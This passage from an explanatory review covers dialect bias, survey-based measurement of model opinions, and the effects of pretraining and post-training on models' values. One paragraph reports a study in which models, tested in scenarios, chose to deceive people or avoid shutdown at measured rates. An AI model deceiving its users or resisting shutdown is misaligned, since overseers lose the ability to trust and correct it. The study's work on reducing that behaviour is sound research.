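Some of this increase may reflect greater competence. A small model that confuses the two writers will score closer to zero, whatever it associates with dialects. A larger model may also have learned more about Germany, where dialects are more common in the countryside, so recommending a rural home to the dialect writer is partly a reasonable inference. That does not explain why Qwen 2.5 72B had a bias of 0.99 for carelessness.

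Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. Bui and colleagues note that safety work focuses on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialects. If so, overt prejudice may fall mainly where developers work to reduce it, not as a general result of model growth.

### How better predictions can strengthen a stereotype

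Suppose that in a corpus, the word "lazy" follows quotations in AAL 1.5 times as often as it follows similar quotations in standard English. A model too small to distinguish the dialects would have a score near zero for "lazy." As the model improves, its score should approach 0.41, the natural log of 1.5, because matching the corpus lowers its loss. A crawl ten times as large with the same proportions would only help the model estimate this ratio more precisely.

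Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn these associations from text such as parodies of AAL. They argue that developers' filters and human feedback remove much overt racism but leave covert prejudice in place because few people look for it. This could explain why the two kinds of prejudice move in opposite directions, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training text.

Larger corpora are not necessarily better balanced between varieties. In *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often the words in 1,813 American-British pairs appeared in six corpora. American spellings such as "color" made up 75 percent of the total in C4 and 77 percent in RefinedWeb, which has almost four times as many tokens. British forms also take more tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, they took about 5 percent more when the spelling differed and 16 percent more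 when the word itself differed, as with "holiday" for "vacation."

Nayeem and Rafiei report that models' output favors American English too. This preference differs from prejudice, since British English has high prestige and writing "color" to a user in London implies no judgment of that user's character. A variety's small share of the corpus can explain why a model rarely uses it, but not why the model associates it with laziness.

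Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, give some evidence that rarity matters for prejudice as well. They used matched-guise probing on ten open models, with 260 sentences in four varieties and adjectives that a landlord, neighbor or roommate might care about:

| Variety | Perplexity | Average score of negative adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| AAL | 243 | +0.154 |
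| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.123 |
| Standard American English | 71 | 0 (baseline) |
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.167 |

The varieties that the models predicted worst had the most negative associations (correlation 0.92), but four varieties are too few to establish a pattern. Also, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made the standard ones unusually easy to predict. If poor prediction caused the prejudice, the prejudice should fall as larger models get better at predicting AAL, but Hofmann and colleagues found that it rose.

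The models' associations were also too specific for rarity alone to explain. For possible neighbors, Pidgin raised the probability of "foreign" the most, by 135 percent, while AAL raised that of "shady" the most, by 74 percent. Pidgin also raised the probability of "corrupt" for tenants, which matches a common stereotype about Nigerians.

### Unnatural sentences and noisy scores

The test sentences could partly explain the results. People who translate tweets into standard English may also make them more formal, so a model could be reacting to formality as well as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues got similar results with unpaired tweets, which avoid this problem but differ in topic as well as dialect.

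The bias seems to depend on the particular dialect rather than on unusual text in general. To test this, Bui and colleagues added errors, such as missing letters or extra words, to about half of the words in the standard German texts, chosen at random. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against this damaged text, and the difference was significant for most models. Hofmann and colleagues also found that neither noisy text nor dialects such as Appalachian English could explain their results.

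Small differences in these scores still deserve caution. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as "likes red" and "likes blue," the scores still changed. On average, the changes due to dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those due to the trivial differences. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which is hard to read as a coherent stereotype. Agreement between models is better evidence than any single score. In the roommate test, for example, AAL raised the average score of negative adjectives in all ten models.

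### Comparing two people directly

Bui and colleagues' prompts make a model choose between two writers, so even a slight tendency can produce a score near 1 if the model follows it every time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested how much this kind of prompt matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets in AAL and their standard versions on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models rated each tweet alone, then both versions together.

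The researchers measured effect size by dividing the average difference in ratings by the standard deviation of the differences, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated the AAL versions worse, but most effects were small or moderate. When the models compared the tweets directly, the effects were 52 percent larger on average in DeepSeek-V3 and larger for most traits in the other two models. Other Llama models did not consistently show this increase.

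Forced choices can therefore exaggerate the bias, but they do not create all of it. They also resemble some real uses, such as ranking job applicants, where a small difference in ratings can decide who gets an interview.

The effects in separate ratings also varied by trait. They were largest for how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet was, and close to zero for determination. Rating a casual tweet as unsophisticated is partly a judgment of its style, so the largest effects are weaker evidence of prejudice against the writer than an association with laziness or crime would be.

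### The effect of post-training

Bui and colleagues compared only post-trained models of different sizes, so the larger ones might be more biased because post-training affects them differently. Results for base models suggest that this probably isn't the full explanation, though they concern social stereotypes in general. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama base models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Agreement with openly stated stereotypes fell to 3 percent in the largest model. But when the models had to match names or words for groups with traits or occupations, stereotypical answers became more common with size, reaching about 72 percent.

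The larger models had often also trained on more tokens, so the study cannot separate the effects of model size and training data. Its results for race are also weaker than its averages suggest. A model that chose names at random would give the stereotypical answer about 28 percent of the time. The study's six post-trained models gave it 27 to 46 percent of the time for race, compared with 73 to 100 percent for gender and occupations.

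Further training on human preferences nearly eliminated agreement with open stereotypes in the 1-billion and 3-billion models but left the stereotypical matches about as common as before. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect when they compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which share pretraining. Post-training reduced open agreement with negative statements about Black people from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when the model had to assign the words "black" and "white" to good and bad things, it assigned "black" to the bad ones 91.4 percent of the time, up from 64.1 percent before post-training.

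Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" as colors, which may have kept its safety training from taking effect. Covert prejudice against AAL could persist for a similar reason, since a tweet in AAL need not mention race. But the high figure may partly reflect ordinary color symbolism, such as a "black mood," and Sun and colleagues did not test dialect. Reward models might also contribute. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models often scored AAL lower, but Yang found no consistent direction.

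### Results where bias fell

Making race more apparent reduced bias in some tests. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colors, the post-trained model made the negative association with Black people 38.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. In an 8-billion-parameter model, changing the internal activations for "black" and "white" so that they represented race reduced biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect somewhat reduced bias in Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when they rated tweets one at a time, but not when DeepSeek-V3 compared two tweets.

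Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give each AAL tweet the same ratings as its standard version. This reduced the differences in ratings for about half the traits, including incoherence and unsophistication, but increased them for others, such as rudeness. The results were also mixed when the model compared tweets side by side.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method that changes a model's activations at runtime, without retraining. It made six models more likely to continue AAL text in AAL, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative tested. However, the method targets the dialect a model writes in, and a model that replies in AAL might still recommend AAL speakers for worse jobs.

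None of these improvements came from adding pretraining data. Gender associations in Wang and colleagues' image models did not change with the number of unique examples, so those results also give little reason to expect that a larger crawl alone would reduce prejudice.

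## Whose opinions and values a model expresses

The opinions a model expresses depend partly on decoding, the procedure that picks an answer from the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a user asks what should happen to the death penalty, and the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "keep it," 20 percent to "abolish it" and 10 percent to "keep it only for terrorism." The model represents all three views, but decoding settings determine how often it expresses each.

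The program usually picks an answer at random after adjusting the probabilities with a temperature. Developers use the same formula to give rare languages a larger share of the training data, but a temperature below 1 does the opposite, favoring the most likely answer. At 0.5, the program squares the three probabilities (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, then divides each square by their sum, 0.54. About 91 percent of users would get the first answer, 7 percent the second and 2 percent the third. If the program always takes the most likely answer, everyone gets the first.

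The rarest view loses the largest fraction of its share, although the model is unchanged. The effect on longer answers is harder to calculate because the program applies the temperature to every token.

### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers usually measure a model's opinions with questions from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, leaving out refusals, and compared the result with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. For each question they calculated:

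alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose four answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all," and people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across them. If a model always answers "a great deal," 30 percent of the probability would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps, so W is 1.0 and the alignment is 0.67. A model that gives every answer 25 percent has a W of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83, although those equal probabilities may reflect no information about the question.

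High scores for weak models therefore mean little. In the study, ada, OpenAI's smallest base model, matched all the groups in the table below better than any other model did. The table compares a larger OpenAI base model with one that OpenAI had trained on human feedback:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
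| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model matched every group's opinions less closely, with the largest drop for very conservative and low-income Americans. One reason is that it typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single answer. On contentious topics, this was usually the most common answer among liberals and moderates, so the model reduced liberals' range of opinions to one. Every model tested matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match a little, but the differences between groups remained.

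Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 83 percent of Russians and 49 percent of Turks chose that answer, as did 41 percent of Americans, who were among the people the model matched best.

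When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 percent of the time, though only about 31 percent of Russians hold that view. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

### Larger and newer models

Newer models seem to match surveys better in several languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions asked in 66 countries and regions. They had each model answer with a set of percentages instead of a single choice. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.86. Asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons, though for GPT-5 it helped with China but not with Germany.

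Differences between countries remained. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.82 for China and 0.79 for Egypt. Raw scores can mislead, because a moderate answer fits any country whose opinions are close to the world average. Liu, Kaneko and Chu therefore checked how well the average human answer fits each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched most countries less well than this average did, including Chile, where its raw score was 0.89. It matched the United States about as well as the average did, and some other developed countries better.

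Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 45 models of different sizes. They combined 20 datasets of human answers and used a score that gives no credit for an even split:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to an even split)

Here the distance is the share of probability that would have to move, no matter how far it moves. The benchmark averages the lower distance over a dataset. In the 40–30–20–10 example, an even split scores 0 and always answering "a great deal" scores −200.

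The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and ten models scored below zero. Within model families, scores generally rose with the logarithm of parameter count. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models, for instance, scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. Larger models therefore generally give better estimates of how people divide. But post-training improved the estimates only on questions where people largely agree, and worsened them on questions where people are divided, which is where minority views have the most support.

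A model may also estimate the spread of opinion well without giving varied answers. Hu and colleagues took base models' answers from their probabilities, but asked post-trained models to state percentages, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu did. A model could state that 41 percent of Americans prefer a strong economy and still choose democracy every time a user asks. So these results are better evidence of which views a model represents than of which it expresses.

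Studies disagree about how a model's size affects its political leaning. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular models with the positions of German parties, using the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that helps voters choose a party. The models leaned toward left-wing parties, and the larger ones leaned most. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size had little effect in the Llama and Falcon families. The base models it tested were close to neutral, and instruction tuning moved them left.

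Part of the disagreement may come from how consistently models answer. A small model that agrees with a statement in one wording and rejects it in another scores near the center, whatever opinions its training text contained. A score near zero can therefore mean either balanced or erratic answers. The same problem affects base models, which often fail to follow questionnaire instructions.

Size may also matter when models discuss a question with one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that in groups of AI agents, larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, though the effect was strong only for Qwen 2.5.

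### How opinions get from the training text into the model

Partisan text can change a model's opinions. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from Reddit or news sites. They scored the models on the Political Compass, a 62-statement test with scales from −10 to 10. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal).

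The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text, whether left or right, but most shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points with Reddit text and 0.64 with news. The researchers had filtered out hateful posts, so the shifts came from ordinary partisan writing.

For larger models, the evidence is a correlation. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had language models classify their politics. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they compared the balance of support and opposition in the documents with the model's own answers:

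| Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 4.46 | 0.93 |

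Models tended to support the policies their training documents supported, and most base models already did. But this correlation across eight issues does not show that the proportions match, because it would be just as high if a model turned every 60–40 split in the documents into a 95–5 split in its answers. It also cannot separate the effects of the training stages, because the documents favored the same side of each issue in every dataset. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and other curation changed the strength of the political slant on some issues but hardly affected its direction.

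A view's share of web text can also differ from its share of the population. Suppose 30 percent of people oppose the death penalty but write only 10 percent of the web text about it. A base model that matched the text perfectly would give their answer 10 percent of the time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce that to about 1 percent. A small group that writes a great deal would instead be overrepresented. As with stereotypes about dialects, a larger crawl with the same proportions would not change the 10 percent. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured one opinion's share of the population, the web text and the model's answers, or pretrained models from scratch on larger and smaller corpora with the same balance of opinions.

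Values from pretraining can also affect reward models, which developers build from existing language models and use in post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built from Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love," more than those built from Meta's Llama, which favored words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom." The base models differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical data.

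They also compared 21 pairs of post-trained Llama and Gemma models. If p is the probability that the Gemma model gives a word and q is the probability that the Llama model gives it, the score for that word is:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size. But the score depends on confidence as well as preference. If both models in a pair tripled the probability they gave a word, its score would triple too, even though the ratio between their probabilities stayed the same. The gap may therefore have grown partly because larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers.

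The clearest evidence that pretraining text affects later behavior concerns how AI systems act, not political opinions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on scenarios in which an AI assistant could take a harmful action, such as deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well in such situations reduced this to 9 percent, though the documents made up only about 1 percent of the training tokens. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents.

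A perspective that makes up a tiny share of the corpus can evidently have a large effect if it accounts for much of the text on a particular question. Tice and colleagues had generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario. The effect extended to scenarios without generated documents, where harmful choices fell from 40 to 6 percent before post-training. But a model pretrained with extra documents about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions more often than the ordinary model before post-training and less often afterward, so pretraining alone did not determine the outcome.

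### What post-training changes

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after post-training on 245 survey questions from seven countries. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The models also moved toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia.

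Post-training had less effect on opinions about countries. Ryan and colleagues asked a reward model called Starling questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched American polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 results. Yet the language model trained with those rewards kept almost the same ranking as its base model, Mistral. They conclude that post-training leaves the base model's preferences in place on subjects that the post-training prompts do not cover.

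In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. It changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. This happened even with two datasets that developers had not chosen for their politics. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72 percent of the relevant examples were neutral, and training on it raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. In Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, 67 percent took a supportive stance, and training on it raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 15 points.

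The next stage, preference training, teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Two standard datasets hardly changed the models' stances, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than opinion. Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training toward support for immigration with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. Training toward opposition moved the model only partway toward that position. PPO had almost no effect, because it penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

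These studies used existing data or pairs with a fixed winner, so they could not show how a model treats a mixture of opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They made 11 training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three base models on each set.

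Every sequence of training methods amplified the imbalance in the training examples. If 70 percent of the examples took the Democratic side, the models took that side on more than 70 percent of the questions where they agreed with either party. The researchers also found this amplification when they compared the models' full probabilities, so decoding did not cause it. On questions that the training examples did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

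This is the most direct evidence that a model can express a minority view less often than the view appears in its training examples. But it comes from fine-tuning on opinion questions, and pretraining on web pages may work differently.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly equal numbers of examples from both sides corrected the imbalance, bringing every model back to equal agreement with both sides, however partisan it had been. DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they started, and correcting an extreme preference required a clear majority of examples from the opposing side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of examples.

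Post-training does not have to narrow the range of answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were less well calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. But a different training method, designed to preserve a range of possible answers, gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. The subject of the training can also matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to be helpful removed much of the compassion for animals it had learned late in pretraining, but training it on programming did not.

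### Whether different models give similar answers

If one model rarely expresses an opinion, a user could try another, but this helps only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they differ little, even on open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reported that models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find the two clusters. They also objected that the wider claim relied on comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, since any two metaphors about time resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the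 hivemind is real.

There are reasons to expect different models to express similar opinions. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in non-overlapping pretraining corpora were almost identical in direction, with an average correlation of 0.96. Training on another model's outputs can also pass on its opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of larger ones that favored one political party, and the small models acquired the preference even when the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions.

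### Objections to the survey method

Surveys assume that respondents have fairly stable opinions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) questions whether models do. It also tests whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. It finds significant limitations in using surveys to evaluate models and shows that a narrow choice of experiments can give an incomplete picture.

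*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models on a widely used map of cultural values and found that measurement noise exceeded the cultural differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Some models refused so many questions that they could not be placed on the map. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the method used to get answers from models strongly affected how well they reproduced individual people's survey answers, and *Only a Little to the Left* found that several models' positions depended on which political questionnaire they were given.

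Researchers have replied mainly by repeating their measurements. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompt format or the order of the answers. Ceron and colleagues gave the models 72 versions of each statement, including negated ones, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Bhatia and colleagues classified the stance of free-form answers instead of using multiple choice.

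These precautions support broad findings better than precise ones. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* itself confirmed that models cluster toward Western positions, so the noise does not erase the overall pattern. But because of the noise, a small difference between two models, or a model's answer to a single question, is weak evidence.

Repetition also cannot show whether a model's survey answers predict what it writes in conversation. Developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet the post-trained models that Santurkar and colleagues tested seldom refused a multiple-choice question. A model that picks a side on abortion in a survey might only summarize the debate when a user asks about it in a chat.

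### Disagreement about the aim

Whether that summary is better than an opinion depends on what the model is meant to do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three aims. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers are distributed like those of a chosen population. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer, however few people would give it. Under steerable pluralism, a model can faithfully take on a particular perspective.

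If 10 percent of people hold a particular view on the death penalty, a distributional model would express it in a tenth of its answers. An Overton model would include it in every answer, provided it counted as reasonable. A steerable model might mention it only if a user asked, but would then have to state it as its supporters would.

Matching a population's opinions makes sense for simulating a survey, and researchers can measure the match. But someone must choose the population, and an answer that suits the United States may suit Nigeria badly. Liu, Kaneko and Chu treat the average of human opinion worldwide as a plausible goal, although that average may not match any single country's view. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a perfect match would also reproduce people's prejudices. A user who asks only once would still get a single view, usually the majority's.

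Giving traditions equal standing protects small groups from being outnumbered. Liu, Xu and colleagues apply a version of this idea when they count a model as neutral if it agrees equally often with two groups, regardless of their size. But someone has to decide what counts as a tradition and which views are reasonable. If a church splits in two, for example, a rule that counts churches would wrongly give its members twice the attention. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their training data contains. They do not call for equal balance, because giving every opinion the same room could extend to apologies for Nazism.

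Steering a model toward a requested perspective avoids choosing one answer for everybody, and it depends most directly on what the model learned in pretraining. A model cannot faithfully state a position it has hardly read about and can give a stereotype instead, as when Durmus and colleagues asked for a Russian view and got exaggerated answers. Santurkar and colleagues add that models that adopt each user's perspective could create echo chambers. Steering also requires users to know which view to ask for, so it does little for someone who has never heard of the minority position.
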